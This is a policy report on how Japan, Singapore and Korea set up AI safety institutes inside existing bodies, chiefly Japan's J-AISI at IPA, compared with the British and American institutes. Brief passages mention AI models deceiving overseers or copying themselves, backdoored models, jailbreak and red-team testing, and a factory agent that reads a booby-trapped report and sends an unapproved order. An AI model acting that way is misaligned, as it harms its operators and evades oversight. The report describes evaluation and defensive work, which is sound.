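# How Japan, Singapore and Korea housed their AI safety institutes inside existing bodies

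## What an AI safety institute is, and three ways to house one

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI systems and normally has no power to regulate them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in late 2023. Japan, Singapore and Korea followed in 2024 without founding new agencies. Japan put its institute's secretariat inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency that answers to the industry ministry and the Digital Agency. Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its national institute. Korea opened its institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded laboratory.

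### What the institutes do, and what they cannot do

Most of an institute's work revolves around evaluations, which are structured tests in which staff set an AI model tasks to find out what it can do and whether its safeguards hold. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that set up the first institute, lists four things to test for: abilities that would help a criminal or a hostile state, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, weaknesses in a system's safeguards, and any tendency to slip out of human control, for instance by deceiving its overseers or copying itself.

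By May 2024 the British institute had tested whether models could assist cyber-attacks or supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, and how easily users could persuade them to ignore their safeguards. More recently the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, measured the hacking skills of models whose trained parameters anyone can download. It found that the best of them matched the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Such estimates can help ministers judge how long a dangerous ability will stay limited to a few companies.

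*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) sorts the remaining activity of the British, American and Japanese institutes into research, standards and cooperation. Research includes developing better tests and "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. Standards include guidance for companies, such as the American institute's 2024 draft on how developers should manage the risk that people misuse their models. Cooperation covers agreements between institutes to share methods, and contacts with AI companies, without which the institutes would have little to test.

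None of this lets an institute give orders. The British plan stated that the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe", and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. Access to unreleased models therefore depends on the companies' consent. Three years after the founding, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, the institute still had no legal power to make a company share a model and relied on goodwill. When the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke about dangerous systems in October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) appealed to developers not to release a system if they could not control the risks.

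Araujo and colleagues think the institutes' lack of power has helped them in some ways. It spares them the procedures that go with regulating and keeps them out of some political fights. Companies may also give a weak government body access because they fear a stronger one would come next. This last point is plausible, but it is an inference about company motives and hard to check.

The definition includes the word "normally" because of the European Union's AI Office, which tests models and deals with the institutes as a counterpart but also regulates the whole European AI market.

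### Where Britain and the United States put theirs

The British institute began as a team inside a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million, and in September renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023. A week later *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee chair, described the change as a move to "a more permanent structure". The taskforce's researchers became the core of the institute, and its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, stayed on. The taskforce's two other jobs, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the country's AI capabilities, remained with policy staff in DSIT.

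DSIT's founding paper described the institute as "a new institution". Administratively it was a directorate, or division, of the ministry, and its own website called it a directorate. It was to receive annual funding for the rest of the decade, as long as it continued to show a need for the money. By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

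The name changed again on 14 February 2025, to AI Security Institute. A ministerial letter, *Letter AI Security Institute*, said that the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks and leave bias and freedom of speech to other parts of the department. The UK government's entry for the *AI Safety Institute* lists it as closed on that date because of a change of name, though the same body carried on.

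In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the institute's host department, DSIT, and divided its work among other departments. According to the Cabinet Office's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute, AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption would all move to the Cabinet Office, the central department that supports the prime minister. The institute kept its name and was testing the newest models in October 2026.

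In November 2023, the US government announced that it would house its AI Safety Institute in an existing agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Department of Commerce and develops measurement methods and technical standards. The institute started small, with $10 million. Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen staff in 2024, but *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2026), a set of slides on strengthening the Japanese institute, gives about 30 for that year. In June 2025, the US government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus towards national security and competition with other countries. It was still part of NIST in April 2026, according to the Japanese slides.

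The first two institutes, in Britain and the United States, each had a host, meaning an existing organisation that contains the institute and whose staff rules, budget and legal status it uses. Japan, Singapore and Korea were therefore not departing from British and American practice when they set up institutes without creating new agencies. The countries differed in the kind of host they used (a ministry in Britain, a standards agency in the United States, a promotion agency in Japan, a university in Singapore and a laboratory in Korea) and in whether the government created anything new inside it.

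### Three forms

A government can create a new legal body for its institute, usually by passing a law. That body then employs people and signs contracts in its own name. The government can also set up a new unit inside an existing body, as Britain and the United States did. Or it can designate an existing body as the national institute, giving it the title and duties without creating a new organisation.

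Suppose a government has $10 million a year and wants thirty people to test AI models. Much depends on the form of institute it picks, roughly as follows.

| | New legal body | New unit inside a host | Designation of an existing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget line | Has its own line in the national budget | Draws on the host's budget, where a ministry may earmark a sum for it | Keeps its existing funds, perhaps with an extra grant |
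| Hiring rules | Sets its own pay and contracts, within its founding law | Hires on the host's contracts and pay scale, or borrows staff from elsewhere | Keeps the staff it has, on the terms they have |
| Chain of command | Director answers to a board or a minister | Director answers to the head of the host, and through that person to a ministry | Director keeps the same superiors and also reports to the government on the new duties |
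| Closure | Legislature repeals the law | Host or ministry dissolves the unit by an internal decision | Government withdraws the title, and the body carries on without it |

In practice, designation and hosting can overlap. The Digital Trust Centre was already hosted by a university when Singapore designated it as its national AI safety institute, and it stayed there.

The British reorganisation of 2026 affected bodies in two of the columns. Ofcom, the communications regulator, is a statutory corporation. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, reports that oversight of Ofcom, which two ministries had shared, passed entirely to the culture ministry. Ofcom remained a separate employer with its own legal powers. The AI Security Institute had no such separate status, so it went wherever the government sent its parent ministry's functions. Moves like this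 are easy to order but disruptive. One consultant who works with the government told Ball that nothing would get done before September or October at the earliest, while officials worked out whom they now answered to.

A host can also make an institute harder to change. Japan's Cabinet Office, which directs national AI policy, has considered supervising the Japanese institute's work jointly with the ministries responsible for IPA. Although the institute has no legal existence of its own, this would require a change in the law, according to the Cabinet Office's slides, presumably because IPA's supervision is set by statute.

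Critics of the early institutes complained that they duplicated the work of existing bodies. Placing an institute in a body that already does related work answers part of that complaint, but sometimes the duplication continues inside the host. NIST, for example, runs a programme separate from its AI safety institute, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, which also planned to evaluate models, so in 2024 the agency had two teams with overlapping plans.

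Araujo and colleagues credit the early AI safety institutes with being small, expert and free of complicated procedures, but a unit inside a host takes on whatever procedures the host has. Britain dealt with this partly by making a special effort to recruit, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge that it has brought top technical people into government even though private companies pay more. It is unclear whether an Asian institute inside a promotion agency or a public laboratory could do the same.

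### Four explanations

Three motives might account for the choices in Tokyo, Singapore and Seoul. One is emulation, which means adopting a policy because respected countries have it rather than because anyone has shown that it works. Singapore, for example, had agreed to partner with the British institute by the day it launched, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

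Another explanation is that a government needed something it could call an institute in order to join the international network. The network, which first met in November 2024, is made up of institutes and equivalent bodies from nine countries and the EU.

The remaining motive is a lack of resources. A government with little money and few specialists can use a host body's offices, payroll and researchers to open an institute within months.

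The rival explanation is administrative habit. Governments routinely give new technical tasks to existing agencies, and on this view Japan, Singapore and Korea did the same with AI safety, as they would have done with a programme on batteries or cybersecurity.

Two of the four explanations, emulation and network membership, mainly explain why a country wanted an institute. The other two, limited resources and habit, explain why it put the institute inside an existing body. A government could have wanted an institute because Britain had one, then placed it in an old agency out of habit. The explanations therefore compete less than they seem to, and the harder question is which of them explains the choice of host.

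Official documents rarely explain why a government housed its institute where it did. In its 2023 paper, DSIT argues at length that governments should test AI systems themselves, but on location it says only that the institute grew out of the taskforce. The institute's website later said that its founders designed it "like a startup in the government". This reads as a reason for the arrangement, but the page also serves to impress recruits and partners. The Japanese slides of 2026 list a sequence of events (the British summit of November 2023, the British and American institutes, then an instruction from the Japanese prime minister) and give no reason for choosing IPA. Scholarship has not answered the question either. Araujo and colleagues treat the question of why the institutes emerged as beyond their scope.

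The remaining option is to infer motives from four kinds of evidence, each with a weakness. Timing is much better for ruling motives out than for confirming them. A government that chose a host before anyone had proposed the network can hardly have done so in order to join it. But a quick decision after the British launch is consistent with copying Britain and also with being short of staff and taking the nearest agency.

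Official wording shows which countries ministers had in mind. But ministers like to mention admired allies whatever their reasons for a decision, so a reference to Britain in a speech is weak evidence of British influence unless the institute's design also resembles Britain's.

Budgets and a government's later conduct are most useful as evidence when considered together. If scarcity drove the decision to use a host body, the institute should start with borrowed staff and little money of its own, and the case for keeping it there should weaken once money arrives. A government that finds the funds, multiplies the staff and still leaves the institute in place must have had some further reason, even if only that moving it would be a nuisance. The most telling evidence of administrative habit is where the same government put its earlier technical programmes outside AI.

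## Japan, 2024: a cross-ministry institute with its office in the Information-technology Promotion Agency

Japan was the first of the three governments to open an institute, and its officials produced minutes, slides, answers to questions from the public and, a year later, a frank status report. These documents make it fairly clear why the government wanted an institute, and one gives a partial reason for choosing IPA.

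### From the Hiroshima summit to the launch

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023. At the Hiroshima summit that May, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida proposed the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on common rules for generative AI. By October the G7 governments had agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers, and in December they completed a broader policy framework. At home, Kishida had also set up the AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts.

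On 14 December 2023 the digital policy group of Kishida's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) published a short list of urgent proposals, *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (LDP, 2023). The group praised the Hiroshima AI Process but warned that the world was already looking beyond rule-making, citing the British summit, the new British and American institutes and the American executive order on AI. It asked the government to create an AI safety institute quickly, staff it with experts in national security, cybersecurity and AI from across the ministries, and connect it with the British and American ones. It also noted that officials in the government's existing AI teams did this work on top of their normal jobs, and asked for full-time staff. The group did not suggest a host for the institute.

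A week later, on 21 December, Kishida closed a 25-minute meeting of the AI Strategy Council by announcing the institute. According to the minutes, *第７回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2023), he said that international awareness of AI safety was rising and that Britain and the United States were creating bodies to research it. He said Japan needed its own body to work with them, study ways of evaluating AI safety and draw up standards, and he wanted it open around January. The council members' recorded comments are about company guidelines, disinformation and industrial policy. The minutes record no discussion of what form the institute should take, and Kishida did not name a host.

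Later official accounts tie the institute more closely to the Hiroshima AI Process than Kishida's speech did. In the speech, the process leads to guidelines for Japanese companies, and the institute comes up afterwards as a separate point, with a mention of Britain and the United States. *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (Japan AISI, 2026), a set of slides from July 2026, presents the founding as the result of discussions in the Hiroshima AI Process. Kishida's words at the time deserve more weight, because officials writing two years later had an obvious interest in a Japanese origin story.

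The Hiroshima AI Process still gave Japan a motive that other countries lacked. Japan had sponsored a code of conduct, which is of little use if nobody can tell whether a company's system meets it. In a message to the Seoul summit of May 2024, *ＡＩソウル・サミット 首脳セッション 岸田総理発言（ビデオメッセージ）* (岸田, 2024), Kishida argued that governments had to deepen their discussion of AI safety if they wanted developers to follow the code, and then mentioned the new institute. Plausibly, then, Britain and the United States supplied the model for the institute, and the Hiroshima process gave Kishida a reason to want one soon.

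The institute opened on 14 February 2024, a few weeks later than planned. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) gave the official reason in *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (METI, 2024): "growing international interests about the AI safety". The Cabinet Office and IPA used almost the same words in a joint paper that month, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2024), and added that Japan was taking similar steps to the United States and Britain. METI repeated this reason in January 2025 in a spending plan for safety surveys, *AI安全性確保に関する調査・分析・普及展開事業* (METI, 2025).

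In February, METI listed three provisional tasks for the institute: studying standards for evaluating AI safety, working out how to carry out such evaluations, and cooperating with foreign institutes. The list did not include accrediting AI companies, which Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024* had reported as a possible task when Kishida announced the institute the previous December.

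### What IPA is

IPA is a public agency that carries out government policy on information technology. The government funds it mainly through an annual grant, sets its targets for several years at a time and grades its performance each year. The government founded a predecessor in October 1970 to promote the software industry, according to an overview by IPA's parent ministry, *独立行政法人情報処理推進機構（IPA）の概要* (METI, 2013). The agency began working on information security in the 1990s, early by Japanese standards, and took its present legal form in January 2004.

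By 2013 most of IPA's work was in security. It gathered and shared reports of viruses, software flaws and intrusions, and ran a system that let critical infrastructure operators tell one another about attacks. It also ran the national examination for IT engineers. The exam fees brought in ¥2.6 billion that year, on top of a ¥3.7 billion grant to the agency. IPA had 255 staff, 86 of them part-time.

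A decade later the agency was larger but doing similar work. In a budget request for fiscal 2024, *独立行政法人情報処理推進機構運営費交付金*, METI asked for ¥6.9 billion for IPA, slightly less than the year before. The money was for three fields, which did not include AI safety: designing shared digital infrastructure (for smart buildings and transport, for example), training people in digital skills, and cybersecurity. Kenji Hiramoto, the institute's secretary general, wrote in slides from February 2025 that IPA had more than 600 specialists (Japan AISI, 2025).

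The official evaluation of IPA for fiscal 2024, *独立行政法人 情報処理推進機構の令和６年度における業務の実績に関する評価* (METI and Japan's Digital Agency), lists two responsible ministers, the industry minister and the prime minister, who acts through the Digital Agency. But Matano (俣野, 2026), an IPA executive, in *新しい政策実装ニーズに応える公共機関の経営改革*, dates the Digital Agency's share in supervision to April 2025, more than a year after the institute opened. If Matano's date is right, IPA answered to METI alone when the government placed the institute's office there.

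Matano also counts the institute as one of several new jobs that IPA has taken on since 2024, along with a larger role in cybersecurity and financial support for semiconductor and AI companies. The agency now considers its old name too narrow and is changing the English version to Innovation Platform Agency, which keeps the initials. These changes show that METI found the arrangement convenient enough to repeat, but because they came with or after the institute, they cannot show that the ministry was already in the habit of giving IPA every new digital task.

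### The one reason anyone gave

Four research bodies that did AI research could have made a case for hosting the institute. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) is affiliated with METI, as IPA is. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) works with the communications ministry, and the National Institute of Informatics (NII) and RIKEN, a large natural-science institute, work with the education and science ministry. At the December council meeting, the education minister, Masahito Moriyama, submitted a written statement that promised, in a single sentence, to mobilise NII and RIKEN for AI development and to contribute to AI safety.

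The only stated reason for choosing IPA comes from Hiramoto's written answers to audience questions from a public lecture on AI regulation in July 2024 (平本, 2024, *当日寄せられたご質問と回答*). Asked whether AI risks differ from ordinary computer risks, Hiramoto replied that there was almost no difference, apart from some technical additions such as the use of generated images to fool face recognition. Hiramoto added that one reason for putting the secretariat in IPA was that the agency already had a security centre whose surveys covered AI, and some people worked for both.

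This is decent evidence, since Hiramoto headed both the secretariat and the IPA department that contained it. But Hiramoto was speaking as an IPA manager, five months after the decision, and called this "one of the reasons" without naming the others. Hiramoto also did not compare IPA with the research institutes, even when another questioner pointed out that AIST was already active in writing international AI standards. Hiramoto answered that the AI safety institute met AIST often and wanted Japan to work as one team. METI's launch release and the joint paper of February 2024 contain no comparison either.

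The institute's intended job may partly explain why the government housed it in IPA. Japan AISI's 2024 English slides, *AI Safety Institute (AISI)*, state that "AISI is not an R&D organization." Its job was to survey what others were doing, write guidance, follow standards and keep ministries, companies and foreign institutes in touch. IPA had done that sort of work on security for decades, unlike a laboratory such as RIKEN. On this view, the government needed an office to coordinate the research institutes, which would go on doing the research.

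IPA also already employed a suitable person to lead the institute. Hiramoto had worked for METI, the Cabinet Secretariat and the Digital Agency before taking over IPA's Digital Infrastructure Center in July 2023, and became the institute's secretary general when it launched the following February. The government needed an office within weeks, and Hiramoto knew most of the ministries involved. No official has given this as a reason for choosing IPA, though, and Hiramoto's appointment could equally have followed from that choice.

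### Fifteen members and a small office

Hiramoto's slides of February 2025 accurately label J-AISI a "virtual organization". It consists of existing government bodies, which remain unchanged, and a small office. The office is a new unit inside an existing agency, much like the American institute in NIST, but the committees above it belong to the government as a whole.

The institute began with ten member ministries and agencies: the Cabinet Office, the National Security Secretariat, the government's cybersecurity centre, the National Police Agency, the Digital Agency, and the ministries of communications, foreign affairs, education and science, industry, and defence. It also had five public bodies: IPA, AIST, NICT, NII and RIKEN. By April 2025 the ministries of health, agriculture and land had joined. This brought the number of ministries and agencies to twelve rather than thirteen, because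 officials had begun to count the security secretariat and the cybersecurity office, both part of the Cabinet Secretariat, as one member.

At the top, a liaison council of all the members, run by the Cabinet Office, sets government policy on AI safety. It was meant to meet two or three times a year, and first met on 29 February 2024, for 35 minutes. According to the minutes, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回）議事要旨* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2024), the science and technology minister, Sanae Takaichi, asked the ministries and institutes for ideas and people. The institute evidently depended on its members for staff from the beginning. Members could lend staff by sending them to sit on committees, giving them a second post in the institute or seconding them to it.

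A steering committee below the council discusses the institute's programme about once a month. The institute's director chairs it, and its members are division heads from the ministries and representatives of the public bodies. By March 2025 it had a smaller board that met about once a week, under rules in *AI セーフティ・インスティテュート運営委員会等設置要綱* (Japan AISI, 2025).

The secretariat in IPA's Digital Infrastructure Center does the daily work. It began with five teams covering planning, frameworks (guidelines and how they relate to foreign ones), technology, security and standards.

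If a foreign institute proposed a joint project, the February 2024 plan required the secretariat to tell the relevant ministries beforehand what position it intended to take, so that they could check it against government policy. The secretariat then had to report back promptly on the result. Under the 2025 rules, it was to ask the Cabinet Office for help if the ministries needed to settle something among themselves.

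The arrangement also split control of the institute. The Cabinet Office and the council decided what it should work on, while its office, payroll and much of its money came through IPA, and so through METI. A director would have to persuade IPA and METI to provide more staff, but the Cabinet Office and the council to approve a new line of research.

The director, Akiko Murakami, was a company executive, not a civil servant, and worked for the institute part-time. Murakami had started as a language-processing researcher at IBM Japan, moved into software development there, and by 2024 was chief digital officer of the insurer Sompo Japan. At the council's first meeting, Murakami explained that the new post would run alongside the Sompo job. Murakami was still doing both in July 2026, and by then was also group chief data officer at the parent company. Hiramoto, the secretary general, also ran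 an IPA department. For its first two years, the institute's best-known figure was therefore an executive from a company that uses AI, which may have helped it talk to industry but left the director less time for the ministries.

J-AISI completed its structure in August 2024 by signing a partnership agreement with the five public bodies, including its own host. The partners agreed to do research and surveys together, advise the institute and publicise results. Under the February plan, partners would register their related projects with the institute, which would present them to the world as a single programme. This let the institute acquire a research portfolio at little cost. *AISIパートナーシップにおけるAIの安全性に係る取組の紹介* (Japan AISI, 2025), published in September 2025, lists 20 projects, 17 of which belong to the four research institutes. For example, NII was building test data for the safety of language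 models and automating attacks that take several turns of conversation, and RIKEN was studying why small, deliberate changes to an input can fool an AI system. IPA's three projects were on data quality, digital skills and trends in AI security.

### The first year's work

By July 2024 the institute had 25 or 26 people and had been fully at work only since April, according to Hiramoto's lecture *AI 規制について* (平本, 2024). Hiramoto described the institute as a behind-the-scenes organisation that gives technical support to government regulators. It would not instruct or warn companies. If a company ignored a guideline, the ministry responsible for its industry would handle the case under existing law, and the institute would collect such cases and add new risks to its checklists.

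Its main products that year were two guides, published in Japanese in September 2024, with English versions. The *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* is for people who develop or provide AI systems and want to know what to look at when testing them. It builds on the *AI Guidelines for Business*, which the communications and industry ministries had issued in April. The *Red Teaming Methodology Guide on AI Safety* covers red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to get past a system's protections to see whether they work.

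The Cabinet Office and IPA had set target dates at the launch, so it is possible to check how the office performed.

| Output | Target set in February 2024 | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese translation of the US risk management framework | End of March | July 2024 |
| First comparison of that framework with Japan's business guidelines | End of May | April 2024 |
| Guide to evaluation perspectives | July | September 2024 |
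| Guide to red teaming | Draft in August | September 2024 |

Most items came out one to about three months late, which is respectable for a new office of two dozen people. The translation also needed rounds of checking with the American government. The only early item was the comparison, which officials had begun in January 2024, before the institute existed.

The rest of the year's work looks a lot like IPA's. J-AISI and IPA jointly surveyed the security risks that companies face when they use AI, how Americans perceive such threats, and, in December, what AI might do to elections. This supports Hiramoto's explanation, since the security surveys did carry over into the new institute. Staff also gave 60 talks in Japan, advised on rules for government purchases of AI, and joined the secretariat that updates the business guidelines. Murakami became deputy chair of an expert panel that the government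 set up in August to study whether Japan needed new AI laws, so the institute had more influence on policy than its size would suggest.

In 2024 the Japanese institute did little testing of the most capable models for dangerous abilities, which was the work the British institute was founded to do. Its definition of AI safety was much wider than the British list and included fairness, privacy and transparency. Its agenda was narrower in one respect, because the British list had included AI running out of control from the start. Asked about that risk in July 2024, Hiramoto said that the institute knew of it from published work but was not yet considering it. Hiramoto said the institute needed to get the basics right first, though it expected to have to deal with the question later.

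The institute may focus on guidance because the government wanted guidance and chose IPA for being good at it. The February task list favours this explanation over the alternative, that IPA shaped the institute in its own image as an agency that writes guidance. The list already concentrated on surveys, standards and methods, and on testing it included at most a study of what a test environment might look like.

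### What the institute found difficult

In February 2025 J-AISI published an account of its first year, *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (Japan AISI, 2025). It includes a short section on difficulties that is unusually frank for an official report. The complaints are specific and match the organisation charts, so they seem credible even though institutes have reasons to complain in public, especially when they want more money.

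The institute was short of staff. As of January 2025 it had about 30 people, including part-timers. It needed people who could deal with ministry officials, engineers and foreign counterparts, and they were scarce everywhere. J-AISI attributed part of its own shortage to "restrictions on the treatment of civil servants", which presumably means mainly pay, and was trying to get round them by borrowing specialists from private companies. IPA is only partly to blame, because any ministry or public laboratory in Japan would have faced similar limits.

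The other problem was the institute's structure. J-AISI called its governance "multi-layered" and hard to make flexible or quick, because so many agencies took part and because the members of the virtual organisation worked under different information policies and on different systems. These differences probably matter in practice. A police official, a defence official and an NII researcher may each be subject to different rules on which documents they can open, which software they can use and what they can pass on, which can delay the sharing of a draft or a set of test results. The institute's remedy was to build a new system for sharing information across its members.

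This difficulty has little to do with IPA and comes from the decision to make fifteen bodies joint owners of the institute, which the LDP had asked for in December 2023, before anybody had publicly mentioned a host. A secretariat at AIST or NICT would have had the same council above it and the same mismatched systems around it. The real alternative was to put a single ministry in charge, as Britain did. The status report comes close to saying so when it contrasts Britain, where one ministry unified decisions on policy and technology, with Japan, where the Cabinet Office and the ministries direct the institute and the institute then investigates.

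J-AISI also saw an advantage in being part of a government agency, because it could promote national policy on AI safety directly. Ministers seem to have agreed that the institute was worth keeping where it was. In December 2025 the government planned to double the institute's staff, as Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported. The secretariat was still in IPA then, and it was there the following July.

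## Japan, 2025–2026: why the government set out to enlarge the institute

In December 2025 Japan's ruling party and its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, decided to make J-AISI much larger. The Cabinet Office gave the fullest account of why on 7 April 2026, in slides on strengthening the institute that it presented to an interministerial committee on AI strategy. Officials had already made the same assessment early in 2026 in a reply to the party's proposals, *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）* (内閣府). Because they were justifying a decision that politicians had already made, they had a reason to stress the institute's weaknesses. But the Cabinet Office also runs the council that directs J-AISI, so the criticism reflected on the Cabinet Office too.

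### What officials thought was wrong

Japan's Cabinet Office listed 31 staff for J-AISI, some of whom also held posts at IPA or RIKEN, and ¥380 million from the supplementary budget passed partway through fiscal 2024 (about £1.9 million or $2.5 million at the exchange rates in the slides). It listed more than 200 staff and £100 million of initial funding for Britain, and $10 million for the United States. Officials wrote that J-AISI had overwhelmingly less money and fewer staff than its British and American counterparts. This was true of money, although the ¥380 million may leave out what IPA paid from its ordinary grant. It was true of staff only in comparison with Britain, because the officials' own 2024 figure for the American institute was about 30.

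The main complaint was that J-AISI could not evaluate AI systems itself. It had too few researchers and too little equipment to build its own tests, while foreign institutes had dedicated computing facilities and tested the most advanced models before release. Officials wrote that J-AISI produced only guides for companies in-house. It also did no work on some national security questions, such as whether a model contains a backdoor (a hidden way for an outsider to control it) or whether someone has built it to malfunction or to steer people's opinions.

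They also complained that J-AISI did not direct the national laboratories, which had most of the country's expertise in AI safety, and merely used what its partners produced. NII, for example, built data for making the answers of Japanese-language models safer, and J-AISI supplied it to other countries under its own name. J-AISI also hired NEC and other companies to build a tool that automatically checks whether a model produces harmful output, and published the tool under its own name.

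The tool is probably the evaluation software that J-AISI released in September 2025 for anyone to use and modify. In its annual report, *AIセーフティ年次レポート 2025* (Japan AISI, 2026), the institute describes the software as its own work and mentions no contractor. Small public bodies often hire contractors, and the software is equally useful to companies whoever built it. But much of the expertise stays with the contractor, so the institute is little better prepared to test the next model.

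The government had asked for some of this. It had launched J-AISI as a coordinating office, not a research body, and told it to present its partners' projects as a single programme. Two years later the Cabinet Office was comparing J-AISI with the British institute. J-AISI looked inadequate by that standard, although it had done roughly what its founders intended.

Officials blamed the shortage of people and money rather than IPA. The shortage explains why J-AISI built no tests of its own, but it explains less well why the institute could not direct the laboratories. NII, RIKEN and NICT work with other ministries and are tied to J-AISI only by a partnership agreement, and a staff of 200 would not change that. When officials held hearings with the laboratories and consulted the ministries in March 2026, participants asked for a regular forum where the partners could speak frankly. They also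 pointed out that Japan had nowhere to work out its position in international talks on AI safety. The Cabinet Office promised the forum, a map of existing projects to show where J-AISI should fill gaps and, if necessary, a review of the partnership agreements, but none of these would let J-AISI give the laboratories orders.

### Why the government wanted more from it

The government set out to enlarge the institute partly because the institute had new work. Japan's parliament passed a general law on AI on 28 May 2025, and all of it was in force by 1 September. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, the law is meant to encourage AI research and use while dealing with the risks. The law created an AI Strategy Headquarters, made up of the prime minister and the whole cabinet, and required the government to adopt an AI Basic Plan.

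The government has weak powers over companies, as the news site 日本時事新聞 explains in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). Under Article 16 of the law, the government is to collect information about AI, analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. Under Article 7, companies that use AI in their business are asked to cooperate with government policy, but the law sets no penalties. The law gave J-AISI no statutory basis, but in April 2026 the Cabinet Office wanted the institute to give technical help with Article 16 investigations, for instance into deepfakes or AI tools that discriminate in hiring.

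AI-assisted hacking was another reason. The Cabinet Office devoted a page in both of its papers to a November 2025 report by the American AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had found that a group backed by the Chinese state was using its model, Claude, for a spying campaign in which people did only 10 to 20 per cent of the work. The ruling party cited AI-driven cyberattacks when it called for a stronger institute, and Takaichi told ministers to ensure "AI security".

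The industry ministry, METI, had more commercial reasons. In *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), it called the institute's staff and budget weak and warned that Japan was poorly prepared to respond to incidents involving advanced AI whose causes were hard to trace. It argued that this could put companies off using AI, and that a stronger institute would therefore increase private investment. METI was applying for money from a programme that turns research into products and services, so it had reason to stress the economic benefit. But the Cabinet Office took a similar line in April, when it said the institute's purpose was to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

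Officials also thought Japan needed a stronger institute to lead the writing of international rules. The party and Takaichi wanted Japan to host one of the international AI summits soon. Switzerland was already due to host the 2027 summit, so the Cabinet Office was planning for 2028 or later.

These aims require different kinds of work. Defence against hackers and terrorists requires staff who can probe the most capable models for dangerous abilities, as in Britain. Reassuring Japanese companies requires tests for the products they plan to sell or use. In *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート 2026年度以降の活動の方向性について* (村上, 2026), slides from March, the director, Akiko Murakami, said that J-AISI was trying to become able to evaluate AI itself, like the British institute, but gave mostly commercial examples. One was a factory's planning agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) that reads a booby-trapped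 report and sends out an order nobody approved. Another was a care robot guiding a wheelchair user along a route without an escalator.

### Staff, money and a memorandum

The party made its proposals on 19 December 2025 in *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (LDP, 2025). It wanted AI companies around the world to commission J-AISI to test their most advanced models before release. Until J-AISI could run these tests alone, it was to work with other public bodies and companies. The party also wanted J-AISI to get better at evaluating cybersecurity.

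J-AISI already had an agreement with one leading developer, Anthropic. The company signed a memorandum of cooperation with the institute on 29 October 2025, the same day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Takaichi. The two sides agreed to share information and good practice on evaluating models, to develop tools and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for measuring models' capabilities and risks, and to exchange views on where AI is heading.

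In the Cabinet Office's summary, the memorandum includes no promise of access to unreleased models. Officials noted in the same slides that the American institute had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on testing before release. They listed future work for J-AISI that included evaluating new products from companies that had signed memoranda with it. The visit was partly about business. Takaichi thanked Anthropic for supporting Japanese start-ups and cooperating on government use of AI, and said Japan hoped for further investment, including a development base.

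On the same day as the party's proposals, Takaichi told the ministers for AI and for industry to bring in people from companies, universities and every ministry. She wanted 200 staff, as in Britain. In the following months the government also set smaller staffing targets.

| Date | Who set the target | Staff | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | Ruling party's subcommittee on AI | 60 | As soon as possible |
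| 19 December 2025 | Prime Minister Takaichi | 200 | None |
| 23 December 2025 | Cabinet, in the first AI Basic Plan | About double | Immediately |
| 7 April 2026 | Cabinet Office roadmap | 60, then 100 | March 2027, then March 2029 |

The roadmap stops at half of Takaichi's figure of 200. According to the same slides, the British institute was aiming for 300, so J-AISI could meet every target on its roadmap and still fall further behind in absolute numbers. Takaichi's figure gave the ministries a reason to act, but officials planned for 60.

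To reach the staffing target, the party wanted every ministry to send J-AISI at least one person, and those with digital policy duties to send several. In mid-February 2026 the government started asking ministries for secondees (staff on loan), who would arrive between April and July and stay for one or two years. The provisional plan had 13 posts, which mostly involved running the office, dealing with foreign institutes, and writing guidelines for sectors such as health care, robotics and finance. Only three were for security. The secondees would bring the institute from 31 staff to 44, so it would have to hire at least 16 more people itself, including most of those who could build and run tests.

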